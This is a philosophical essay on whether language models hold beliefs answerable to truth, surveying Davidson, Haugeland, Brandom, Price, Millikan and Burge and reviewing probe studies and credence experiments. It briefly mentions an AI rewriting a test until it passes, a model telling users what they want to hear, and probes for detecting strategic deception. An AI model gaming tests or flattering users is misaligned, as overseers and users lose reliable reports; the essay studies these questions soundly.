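Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, supported the second premise with the example of surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, he must notice a contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, so he has a belief about his earlier belief, that it was false. A heat-seeking missile also adjusts when its target moves. An observer who didn't know how it worked might explain its path by a desire to destroy the aeroplane. Davidson thought this observer would be justified but wrong.

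The third premise rests on what Davidson called triangulation. In *Externalisms*, Davidson points out that even sceptics assume beliefs are objectively true or false, since otherwise there would be nothing to doubt, but it is not obvious what makes this possible. His answer involves two creatures and an object. A child learning the word "dog" responds to the dog and to her teacher, and the teacher responds to the dog and to the child. The cause they share determines what the word is about, and when their responses differ, the child has something by which her own response could be wrong. Critics reply that the two always share many causes. Two people watching television both respond to the screen, but also to the light in front of it and the signal in the cable box. Roskies adds that other joint activities could replace speech here. The child must also already see the teacher as part of an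 external world, so she cannot get the idea of one from triangulation.

Roskies's main objection is that "concept of belief" is ambiguous. In a demanding sense, having the concept means being able to attribute false beliefs to other people. Children pass the classic tests of this ability at about four, roughly two years after they start saying things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so the second premise is false. Some experiments that rely less on language suggest that infants have the ability before they can talk, in which case the third premise is false. In a weaker sense, the concept requires only an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson treats surprise as the mark of that understanding, and infants seem capable of surprise. In 1992, Karen Wynn let five-month-olds watch one toy and then another go behind a screen. When the screen came down,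 they looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two.

Davidson could answer that looking longer is not surprise in his sense, because an infant's visual system may register a mismatch without the infant thinking she was wrong. This is a fair reply to Wynn's result, but it abandons the one behavioural test he had offered and leaves the second premise with little independent support. Couto (2022) defends a more modest reading of Davidson, on which he showed only that nobody could ever confirm that creatures without language think. Suppose a dog wags his tail when his owner, who is also the president, comes home. The dog may believe that his owner is home or that the president is, and we cannot tell from his behaviour which of these, or of countless other descriptions, is correct.

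Unlike the dog, language models have a great deal of language, and many of them have little contact with objects. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson declined to decide whether their origin is the only thing that prevents computers from being rational. In a later essay on Alan Turing's imitation game, he argued that typed answers cannot show that a machine means anything by its words, because the questioner cannot see how the words connect with things. On Davidson's view, a transcript in which a chatbot writes "I was wrong, it was 1869" does not reveal whether the chatbot has the concept of error, because that depends on its relations to the world and to other speakers.

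### Standards that objects can defy

In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), John Haugeland looked beyond concepts for the kind of rule that could make a statement true or false. According to Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, he considered the two familiar kinds, biological and social, and found both inadequate. A frog whose eyes and tongue work perfectly will snap at a pellet flicked past it. In biological terms, we can call a mechanism broken or its surroundings unusual, but Haugeland denied that we can say a sound mechanism in normal surroundings has the facts wrong. Social rules fail for a different reason. If everyone in a village greets strangers the same way, that is the correct greeting there, and the village cannot be collectively mistaken about it, although it can be collectively mistaken about whether the well is poisoned.

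Haugeland's alternative was a constitutive standard, a rule that determines what counts as an object of some kind. Chess is his main example, since a piece of wood is a rook only within a game whose rules define how rooks move. Players need the everyday skill of recognising and moving the pieces, and the further skill of telling whether what happens on the board follows the rules. Suppose a player who has promoted no pawns sees both her bishops on white squares, which the rules make impossible. A committed player looks again, asks whether somebody knocked the board, and abandons the game if she cannot put things right.

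Haugeland thought that empirical inquiry works in a similar way. A physicist's instruments can produce a result that her theory rules out, and this possibility allows her to discover that she is wrong about the objects she studies. She may recheck the reading, repair the instrument or revise the theory, and in the worst case she may have to give up a whole way of describing the world. On this account, someone who was indifferent to such results would not be describing objects at all, because nothing could show that she had misdescribed them. The physicist must therefore stay committed to resolving these conflicts even when that is difficult. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Haugeland and Wilfrid Sellars, also treats this resilience as essential to genuine rule-following, and emphasizes that rule-following is social.

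Haugeland had already written in 1979, in a paper on understanding natural language, that "the trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He meant this to explain why computers did not understand stories and conversations, which are full of things that matter to the people in them. Language models now handle most of the texts that defeated programs in 1979, so if not caring affects performance, the effects must appear elsewhere. They might appear in how a system behaves when its results cannot all be right and nobody has asked it to sort them out.

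The account is weakest on where the standards come from. People made the rules of chess, and the rules cannot be false. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* argues that because Haugeland treats the two sorts of skill unequally, his account remains "quasi-conventionalist" and lacks the robust objectivity he wanted. He could reply that the world can make a set of standards unworkable, as it did with some abandoned theories. The account also seems to exclude too much. A toddler who opens the biscuit tin and finds it empty has apparently learned that she was wrong about the biscuits, even though she is not committed to any standards for what biscuits are.

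Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher much influenced by Haugeland, applied the idea to machine learning in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes "reckoning", the calculation and classification that computers do well, from judgment, which he describes as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". His argument starts from the fact that physical processes respond only to what reaches them. A historian reading about the opening of the Suez Canal is physically affected by the ink on the page, not by the event itself. To be right or wrong about the event, she has to treat the ink as a sign of it, and defer to what actually happened when the sign proves bad. Smith thinks that a system can do this only if it distinguishes its own representations from the world and cares about the difference. He argues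 that the approaches of the time did not lead to such a system, but leaves open whether a machine could be one.

It is less clear why the commitment has to be ethical. A historian who is vain, cruel and indifferent to her readers may still check every date. The deference to the world that Smith describes seems to be the part that matters for truth, and a person can have it without the rest of the ethical commitment.

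### Giving and asking for reasons

Robert Brandom ties belief to a social practice. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he compares a child who says "that's red" with a parrot trained to squawk the same words at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but according to Brandom it has no grasp of what follows from the words. The child knows that something red is coloured and is not green all over, and she can say what would count in favour of her claim. Brandom thinks that the content of a claim consists in such inferential links, so on his view the parrot has not said that anything is red.

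He argues that the links exist only among speakers who hold one another to them. A speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment, and others keep track of it, much as players keep score. Someone who says the canal opened in 1869 is committed to its having been open in 1870, and others may ask how she knows. A good answer shows she is entitled to the claim. If she has none, she should withdraw it. A belief is a commitment of this kind, so a creature outside the practice has no beliefs, only dispositions to respond.

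This invites Haugeland's objection to social rules, that a whole community could never be wrong if correctness depends on what speakers treat as correct. Brandom replies that every scorekeeper tracks both what she takes others to be committed to and what she accepts herself. When she describes someone as wrongly believing that the canal opened in 1859, she judges his belief by her own view of the facts. Anyone can judge her beliefs in the same way, or everybody's at once, so in this practice truth is never the same as an opinion, however widely shared. Critics doubt that this establishes more than a difference between points of view.

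A language model draws inferences and answers challenges, which a parrot cannot do. Kublikowski nevertheless uses Brandom's notions of commitment and entitlement to defend what is distinctive about human intelligence. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further, granting that models have some ability to estimate what they know and predict what they would do, but denying that this makes them participants in giving and asking for reasons. "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", it states, because no fact about an isolated system settles its normative status. The paper adopts this position deliberately, but as a result no experiment could count against it. The same premise could support the opposite conclusion. If status comes from how participants treat one another, people might confer it on chatbots by holding them to what they write. At present they can do so only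 in a limited way, since a chatbot that loses an argument usually begins its next conversation with no record of the loss.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

In "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003), Huw Price asks what a community would lose if it had no norm of truth. He distinguishes three norms for assertion. A speaker violates the norm of sincerity if she asserts something she does not believe, and the norm of justification if she believes it without adequate grounds. She violates the third, the norm of truth, if what she asserts is false, even if she was sincere and had good grounds.

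To show what the third norm, truth, adds to the other two, Price imagines people who lack it. He calls them Mo'ans, for "merely opinionated asserters". If one Mo'an says that the canal opened in 1859 and another says 1869, each can check that both are sincere and that both have grounds by their own standards. After that they have nothing left to criticise, and their claims conflict no more than two different orders in a restaurant. Price calls truth "convenient friction" because, among people who recognise the third norm, the disagreement itself shows that somebody has made a mistake, which gives both a reason to look for it.

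Price developed the idea in opposition to Richard Rorty, and recalls presenting the first version at a workshop with him in 1999 (Price 2026). He now connects these issues with Davidson's triangulation, in which two speakers respond to the same world. Knowles (2026) explains that Rorty agreed that truth can't be reduced to justification or usefulness, but denied that it is a norm or goal of inquiry. Rorty thought that aiming at truth and aiming at justification lead to the same conduct, since all anyone can do is seek better reasons and persuade more people. The Mo'ans are a good answer to Rorty if justification means having grounds that one finds adequate oneself. They are a weaker answer if it means being able to satisfy anyone who objects, because speakers with that aim would also have to take disagreement seriously. But those speakers would still need a reason to care about a dissenter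 whom nobody wants to persuade, and the obvious reason is that he might be right.

Price's test applies to a chatbot whose user rejects its answer and insists on 1859. A system that treats the objection as displeasure will try to placate the user. One that reports two equally valid opinions is behaving like a Mo'an. A system that holds truth as a norm must take the objection to mean that someone is wrong, and find out who. This behaviour would be evidence that the system distinguishes truth from approval, though a system trained to show it might do so without caring who was right.

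### Feelings that guide without concepts

People who cannot recall a name often sense that they know it and keep trying. Hart showed experimentally in 1965 that such feelings of knowing are a reliable guide to what people can remember. Proust bases her account of metacognition on feelings like these in *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013). They arise from features of mental activity, such as how quickly and smoothly an answer comes, and they prompt a creature to continue, check or stop. A creature can have them without a concept of memory, belief or truth. Proust distinguishes this procedural metacognition from the conceptual kind, in which people think about their thoughts as thoughts.

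In an experiment Robert Hampton published in 2001, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a test on it for a favourite food or decline the test for a lesser one. They did better on tests they had chosen to take than when they had no choice, and they declined more often when Hampton had shown them no picture. Proust thinks the monkeys evaluated their own memory and acted on the result. Peter Carruthers objects that they may only have expected the favourite food less strongly when the memory was weak, which would involve no assessment of their own minds.

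Feelings can also mislead. A claim tends to seem truer the more often people have heard it, because repetition makes it easier to process. Ease is therefore a sign of truth only when easily processed claims tend to be true, and a creature guided by ease alone could not notice when they weren't. But some monitoring cues are not feelings. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* describes Asher Koriat's division of the cues people use into features of the task, the setting and their own experience while working. A system without feelings could still use the first two, and experiments are needed to find out whether language models have an equivalent of the third.

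### Norms for creatures that cannot reflect

Hilary Kornblith thinks philosophers have overrated reflection. A common argument for requiring it is that a person's beliefs may come from unreliable processes, so she ought to examine them. Kornblith points out that the examination is another psychological process and may be just as unreliable. If we had to check every process before relying on it, we would have to check each check too, without end. But if we can rely on some processes without checking them, reflection is not what makes a belief respectable.

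He also draws on a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position had influenced them. Examining their reasons gave them an explanation and probably more confidence, but it didn't improve their judgment.

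Kornblith holds that animals can know things and respond to evidence without thinking about their beliefs. For example, plovers feign a broken wing to lead intruders away from their nests. They look back, and perform more vigorously if the intruder is not following. In *Making sense of animals*, Susan Hurley takes a compatible view of reasons for action, arguing that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", with reasons tied to a particular context. She agrees with Davidson that an agent with reasons must be able to make mistakes, but denies that this requires full conceptual abilities.

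Defenders of reflection reply that responding to a reason differs from recognising it as one. The plover changes her behaviour when the intruder turns back, but she cannot ask whether looking back is a good way to track the intruder, and nobody blames her for careless observation. Kornblith can accept that people do something more than the plover does while denying that it is different in kind or reliably better. He grounds epistemic norms in desires, because accurate beliefs generally help a creature get whatever it wants. If a language model wants nothing, this gives it no reason to prefer the truth.

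Tyler Burge does not require even desires. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that a perceptual state is accurate or inaccurate whether or not the perceiver can think about accuracy. He identifies perception by constancies, such as seeing a fox as the same size while its image on the retina grows. A visual system that does this separates facts about the fox from facts about the retinal stimulation. Many simple animals have such capacities, and Burge concludes that Davidson confused understanding objectivity with representing objects. A thermostat registers the heat that reaches it but has no constancies, so on Burge's view it does not represent the room.

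Burge also separates accuracy from survival. An animal that flees from every rustle may live longer even though most of its alarms are false, but its perceptions are still subject to a norm of accuracy. One objection is that this norm is only a classification that observers make and the animal never uses. Burge accepts that such norms need not guide the animal. He reserves further norms for critical reasoners, who can think about their reasons as reasons, so his account covers being subject to a standard much better than holding one.

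### Functions from selection and training

Ruth Millikan derives standards from history. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she defines a thing's proper function as what its ancestors did that explains why it exists. A heart that cannot pump blood therefore still has the function of pumping it. A beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn others of danger. The signal exists because some past slaps made other beavers dive when there was danger. If there is no danger this time, the signal is false, even if nothing is wrong with the beaver. Millikan therefore rejects Haugeland's claim that, in biology, a mechanism cannot work properly and still get the facts wrong.

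Millikan's critics ask which facts settle what a signal is about. The frog's ancestors ate flies, but they also snapped at small dark moving things, and selection alone doesn't seem to settle which of these the frog's visual signal is about. Millikan answers by looking at what the rest of the animal needed in order to benefit. The stomach needed food, so the signal is about food. A deeper problem is a version of the objection to Velleman about creatures that nothing designed. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. This Swampman has no history of selection, so on Millikan's account it has no functions and therefore no beliefs.

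Training gives a network a kind of history. It keeps changes to the weights that improved the network's score, so one can ask what each component did that led training to keep it. Millikan allows learning and design to create functions, so lacking biological ancestors does not rule out a network having them. It is unclear whether repeatedly adjusting one set of weights resembles selection among copies closely enough. If it does, two models with identical weights could have different functions, if one was trained and the other got its weights by chance from a random-number generator.

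Pretraining seems to give a model's components the function of matching text, with truth a frequent means to it. A component that helps a model write 1869 after "the Suez Canal opened in" survived pretraining because it matched the text. It also matched the facts, because most writers had the date right, and this partly explains its success. But if most of them had written 1859, the same process would have favoured 1859. Training on ratings would add the function of producing replies that raters prefer, whereas training on automatically checked tasks comes closer to selecting for correct answers. So a model could have states that are correct or incorrect on Millikan's theory, but the standard might not be truth. Nor would having any of these functions amount to caring about truth, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood without trying to pump well.

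### The normative difference

Tadeusz Zawidzki and colleagues apply ideas of this kind to language models in *Human versus artificial social cognition and metacognition: the normative difference*. They say the models still fall short of people in understanding other minds and in monitoring their own thinking. They trace many of these shortfalls to a lack of normative cognition, which is the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect thoughts and behaviour and to regulate oneself and others accordingly. When people attribute a belief to someone, they predict what she will do, and they also justify her conduct or hold her to a standard. Likewise, in metacognition, people both monitor their thinking and bring it into line with norms.

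The paper gives a political explanation for the gap. It finds no inherent technical obstacle to building normative attitudes into models. It argues that developers have not done so because a system with such attitudes would have a claim to something like a person's standing, which would conflict with using it as a tool.

It is easier to show that models know about norms than that they have normative attitudes. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* defines normative guidance as the capacity to represent, endorse and enforce social norms. Language models represent norms fairly well, though with distortions. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 450 scenarios in which someone breaks a norm and asked how violators and observers would feel and respond. The models predicted punishment or disapproval where people expected observers to do nothing,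 and they matched human judgments less well as the social distance between observer and violator grew. A system can make or avoid such errors without endorsing any norm, just as an anthropologist can describe a taboo she does not share. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) works towards a way to study normativity in these systems directly.

The political explanation is the less convincing part of the argument. Anthropic already includes honesty in Claude's constitution, so at least one developer is trying to instil something like a normative attitude. Such training may produce only the matching behaviour, but in that case the obstacle is technical, not political. This objection does not undermine the diagnosis, which leads to the testable prediction that a model without normative cognition might detect its own errors and still not treat them as something it should correct.

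### The conditions compared

The table shows what each account requires for the achievement named beside it. "Grasp of truth" means grasping truth as distinct from approval or justification, and this grasp may show only in practice.

| Account | States that truth can assess | Error signal | Control by that signal | Revision by evidence | Grasp of truth | Commitment or something at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
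| Davidson (having beliefs) | Yes | Yes, as in surprise | Implied | Yes | Yes | No |
| Haugeland (thought about objects) | Yes | Yes, impossible results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cantwell Smith (judgment) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including ethical commitment |
| Brandom (belief as commitment) | Yes | Yes, challenges from others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a social status |
| Price (truth as a norm of assertion) | Yes | Yes, disagreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, disapproval of error |
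| Proust (guiding one's own thinking) | Yes | Yes, feelings | Yes | Partly, by trying again | No | Goals |
| Kornblith (knowledge without reflection) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Desires |
| Burge (accurate perception) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Millikan (representation) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No, but a history of selection |

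## Whether language models have beliefs that truth could govern

Every account of what it takes to hold a standard, from Davidson's to Millikan's, requires states that can be true or false. If a language model has no such states, it has no beliefs for truth to govern, and a chatbot that replaces 1859 with 1869 has only swapped one string of characters for another. Some philosophers and scientists conclude from how the models work that they have no such states. Others think the models' behavior or internal workings justify saying that they have beliefs, at least in a thin sense of the word.

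### The argument from norms

Camila Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, argues that language models, given their structure, cannot have beliefs or intentions if either of two views about belief is correct. On the first, mere constitutivism, there may be a norm of belief, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual way. The second, normativism, gives the norm more substance. Other views, such as Papineau's, deny that belief has a norm in any sense.

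Oddly, models could then have beliefs only if belief had no norm, so if truth were a norm of belief, models would have no beliefs for it to govern. Truth could still matter to how a model works, because its makers and users have their own reasons to want it to be accurate.

The difficult step in the argument is inferring from a model's structure that it has no beliefs. Learning by predicting text is not enough to show this, because on Wedgwood's view the norm applies to a belief however it arose. Mere constitutivism seems to make the inference even harder, since a norm that simply comes with the concept of belief requires very little of a believer. The argument needs a premise about what believers must be able to do, and a reason to think that a network of this design can't do it.

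Grace Helton defends such a premise, which Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply to language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Helton holds that someone has a belief only if she ought to change it when she meets strong evidence against it. But someone ought to do something only if she can. So if she cannot change a state in response to evidence, that state is not a belief. A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, which suggests that the model cannot change its mind about anything.

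Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do learn within a conversation. An older model often does better at giving Marie Curie's nationality if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. In 2021, Xie and colleagues compared GPT-2 with an ideal Bayesian reasoner on tasks like this and found that GPT-2 learned quickly and improved with more examples. Models might therefore have occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment and consist of activations, even if the information in their weights never responds to evidence. Forgetting what they learned would not show that models never believed it, since people also forget things they once believed.

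The reply shows that a model's states can change, but Helton's premise requires that they can change in response to evidence. A model learning from context may also pick up a prompt's style, which is not a response to evidence. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given change follows the evidence. A stricter normativist might add that believers must recognise that they ought to change their minds. This would probably exclude language models, but a serious drawback is that it would also exclude Kornblith's plovers and perhaps toddlers.

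### Contact with the world

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, makes a broader claim in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026). He writes that a language model cannot represent truth, form or revise beliefs, or check its output against the world. He compares the model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body.

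His evidence comes from experiments that gave people and models the same tests of judgment. In one, 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to people's, but the models' justifications reflected patterns in language, such as which words tend to occur together, whereas people referred to outside facts, earlier events and their own experience. Quattrociocchi uses "epistemia" to describe when an observer can no longer tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge.

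The experiment is a good reason not to infer similar reasoning from similar ratings. It is weaker evidence about what produced the ratings, because a justification may not reveal the cause of a judgment, as with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. A person who cites an outlet's past errors may have been influenced by a dislike of its name, and a model that comments on loaded wording may have drawn on information about the outlet in its training text. To find out whether a model represents truth, researchers would have to examine its internal states or check whether its answers are consistent with one another, and collecting justifications does neither.

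In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London similarly warned against using words such as "knows" and "believes" too easily of these systems. When someone asks a bare model who first walked on the Moon, he suggested, they are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the text people have produced. The model responds in the same way when asked where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, although only the Moon walk happened. Shanahan did not extend this to every system built around a model. He thought that belief in the full sense requires the ability to update in the light of evidence from the world, which a bare model of 2022 had no way to get.

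Many current AI systems can test their output by running code or using a proof checker. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents, language models with access to files and software tools, that break a goal into parts, write code, run tests and try again when a plan fails. Suppose an agent writes a function that should return 12, and it returns 11. The 11 enters the agent's context however low a probability the model had assigned it, because it comes from running the code and not from what people usually write about such code. Proof checkers are stricter. Lean, the best known, rejects a formal proof if any step does not follow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent results in which AI had a part, including a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. However fluent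 the text, a proof checker accepts it only if the mathematics is right, though a person still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

A web search is a less independent check because it returns more text that people wrote. An agent that looks up the Suez Canal is in much the same position as a historian who consults an encyclopedia.

So these systems can check their output against something outside themselves. Quattrociocchi could reply that the tools do the checking, and that to the model an error message is only another pattern of text. The tools do perform the check, and this matters because a model can misread a test result or rewrite the test until it passes. But if receiving only text ruled out checking against the world, it would rule it out for people too, since, as Cantwell Smith observed, only the ink on the page reaches the historian. Still, the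 tools don't prove that the model has beliefs. A simple program could make random changes to code, rerun a test after each one, and stop when the test passed, and few people would say that it believed anything about the code.

### Beliefs read off from behaviour

Interpretationists think a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them, and acts rationally on them, predicts its behaviour sufficiently well. What the system is made of does not directly matter. Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of this view, and Davidson held a version of it alongside his stricter demands about language and error. If a coding agent opens the file that handles dates, adds a line to print each date and then corrects the time zone, it is natural to say that it wanted to remove a fault and believed the fault was in that file. Such explanations need both beliefs and desires, because a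 belief leads to different actions depending on what its holder wants.

Eric Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he argues that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and on conscious experience, not on deep facts about cognitive or neural architecture. He thinks that if behaviour matters most, language models may soon have beliefs, and perhaps already do.

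Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues defend a modest version of this in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). They examine two ways of arguing that models have no minds. Critics may show that an impressive ability breaks down when the task changes slightly, or they may explain the behaviour by a cause that involves no mental states, such as imitation of the training text. The paper finds that neither strategy refutes every attribution of mental states. They argue that ordinary practice gives people some reason to ascribe undemanding states such as beliefs and desires to models, though later findings can defeat that reason. States such as conscious experience call for much more caution. This position has the merit of making attributions depend on evidence, so someone who says that a chatbot believes the canal opened in 1869 has to withdraw the claim if the chatbot's other answers do not fit it.

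Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" lets researchers postpone the dispute. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes p. A chatbot that dates the canal to 1869, works out the canal's age from that date and corrects a pupil who writes 1859 has the quasi-belief that the canal opened in 1869. It remains open whether this is also a belief. Hernandez Flowerman's argument doesn't apply to quasi-beliefs, so one can still ask what forms them and what changes them. But it is unclear whether a false quasi-belief is a mistake in the way a false belief is, and a normativist would say that it isn't.

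Goldstein and Levinstein are more hesitant about the evidence from models' behaviour than about the evidence from their internals. They cite a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues in which models played economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A GPT-3 version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder, which looks like learning what the other role involves. Coding agents are better evidence because they make longer plans. But users set their goals, and most sessions begin without any memory of earlier ones. The developer's training, the operator's instructions and the user's requests all influence what an agent does, so its apparent goals may be a patchwork from these sources.

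Goldstein and Levinstein are most troubled by the objection that language models are too unstable to have beliefs. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but a believer's view of the Suez Canal should not depend on how the question is worded. They suggest that each session might contain a separate agent with its own beliefs. This fits the views of Chalmers and of Beckmann and Butlin, who hold that the believer exists only within a conversation. It also makes the claim that models have beliefs harder to refute, because any contradiction between two conversations then counts as a disagreement between two believers.

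Alternatively, they suggest, the model might have stable beliefs but say different things to different people to pursue a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Its answers would then be poor evidence of what it believes. Since an interpretationist relies mostly on answers, she would need some way to tell a model that has stable beliefs but tells users what they want to hear from one that has no stable beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the data leave the question open.

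### Looking for truth inside the network

Researchers can inspect the networks themselves. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that to believe p is to have an internal state that represents p and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions that philosophers have placed on representation and argue that language models meet all of them. The state should carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from some process of selection.

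Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, to report whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers changed the activations so that a square appeared to have the other colour, the network's choice of moves changed to suit the altered board. Memory of past games cannot explain this, because the network played equally well in games that began with the one opening move, of four possible, that its training data had left out.

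Othello-GPT's representation of a board position can be accurate or inaccurate, so it can be assessed for truth, but it is less obvious that the network takes anything to be true. Othello-GPT tracks one board, whereas a language model processes text that includes novels, lies, hypotheses and conflicting opinions. Goldstein and Levinstein note that to have beliefs, a model may need to mark claims internally as true or false and use those marks to help determine what it writes.

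Researchers have looked for such a mark with truth probes. They begin with statements whose truth value they know, such as "the Suez Canal opened in 1869" and "the Suez Canal opened in 1859". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the final token, as a vector h. They then fit a classifier, often of the form

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a number and σ is the function that turned score gaps into probabilities in the reward model. The researchers adjust w and b until p is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones, and leave the language model itself unchanged. The real test is whether the probe works on statements it has not seen, preferably about other subjects.

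Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in this way in 2023. Burns and colleagues had found a method that needs no labels. They paired each statement x⁺ with its negation x⁻ and searched for a probe that makes the following quantity small:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is large when the two probabilities do not add up to 1, and the second is large when the probe gives both statements a probability of 0.5. The hope was that truth would be the property that best kept both terms small.

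Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that the probes failed to generalise in very basic ways. Probes trained on plain statements did badly on the same kind of statement with a "not" in it. A probe may, for example, have learned to associate "Suez Canal" with "1869", in which case it will also classify "the Suez Canal did not open in 1869" as true. The label-free method could satisfy its formula without separating true statements from false ones. Even in principle, the formula does not distinguish truth from the many other properties that switch when a statement is negated, such as being what most people believe or what the text's author would say.

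Later work dealt with part of this. In *Truth Is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found one direction in activation space that separates true from false in both plain and negated statements, and another whose meaning reverses with negation. Probes trained only on plain statements had mixed the two. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to recognise deceptive replies. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies in their tests, which suggests that the activations contain information about whether a reply is honest. But neither result removes the confusion between truth and common opinion. That confusion matters most here because a system that tracks what people generally say will be wrong about every popular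 misconception, even though it is right about the canal.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four criteria for deciding whether an internal state represents a belief. Accuracy requires the state to be right most of the time on subjects the model had a good chance to learn about. Coherence requires the states to be consistent with each other, so if a model represents "the canal opened in 1869" as true, it represents the negation as false. Uniformity requires the same kind of representation across subjects, so that one probe can read it for both canals and chemistry. Use requires the model to draw on the state when it produces its output. Researchers can test for use by steering, which here means adding a vector along the supposed truth direction to the model's activations, and checking whether its answers change accordingly.

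The criteria are meant to be used together, because a probe can meet one of them for the wrong reason. For example, a probe can be accurate on a set of statements by detecting an incidental feature of the true ones. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Herrmann and Levinstein regard the evidence so far as inconclusive. Accuracy and coherence resemble the demands of the truth norm, but here they help an observer decide which states are the beliefs. A model could meet all four criteria and never correct any of its errors.

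### One credence behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested the interpretationist's idea quantitatively. If a model acts on a degree of belief, a single number should connect many of its answers, even when the questions look quite different. They chose three areas, each with an unknown that has two possible values. In the first, a model reads a patient's age, blood pressure history and similar details and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players argue over who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about two conditions of a social science experiment and predicts whether the average outcome was higher in the first condition.

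Each area had 500 cases, and each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one on a five-point scale and one as a range. The other 13 asked for a decision. One was an ordinary choice, such as whether to recommend screening the patient, and the other 12 presented four problems in three versions each. For one problem, the first version set a rule of screening if the probability of disease is at least 20%, another offered a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise, and a third described a missed case as 4 times as bad as a needless test. Someone who maximises expected value would give the same answer to all three, because in each version yes is the better answer when the probability is above 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2.

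Smolin and Wilder assumed a hidden credence z for each case. They tied it to the model's stated probability, whose average they set equal to z, and to each decision by the formula

logit P(yes | z) = a + b · logit(z), with logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)) and b > 0.

Each prompt has its own a and b, which stay the same from case to case. Because b is positive, a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely, and the model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −a/b. Suppose a is 2.8 and b is 2 for the prompt with the 20% rule. The model then switches at a credence of about 0.2, as instructed. It says yes about 88% of the time with a credence of 0.4, and about 17% of the time with a credence of 0.1. A larger b would make the switch sharper. The restrictions on a and b matter because a single number could encode almost any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough.

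They fitted the formulas on one set of cases and tested them on another. In the test, they hid either all the decisions or all three probability reports, inferred z from the answers they could see, and predicted the hidden ones. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5. Of the nine models, the most capable had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95, and z explained 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models did much worse, and their choices rose with z only weakly and noisily.

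Several further results make it harder to attribute this to a lucky choice of formula. Adding a second hidden number, or letting the curves bend more freely, did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate for a framing or an area that Smolin and Wilder had left out of the fitting. In these models, the stated probability alone also gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together.

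Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was described differently. People also treat bets differently, and Smolin and Wilder do not count the discrepancy as proof that the models lack beliefs. They suggest that these models have degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities. The effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study.

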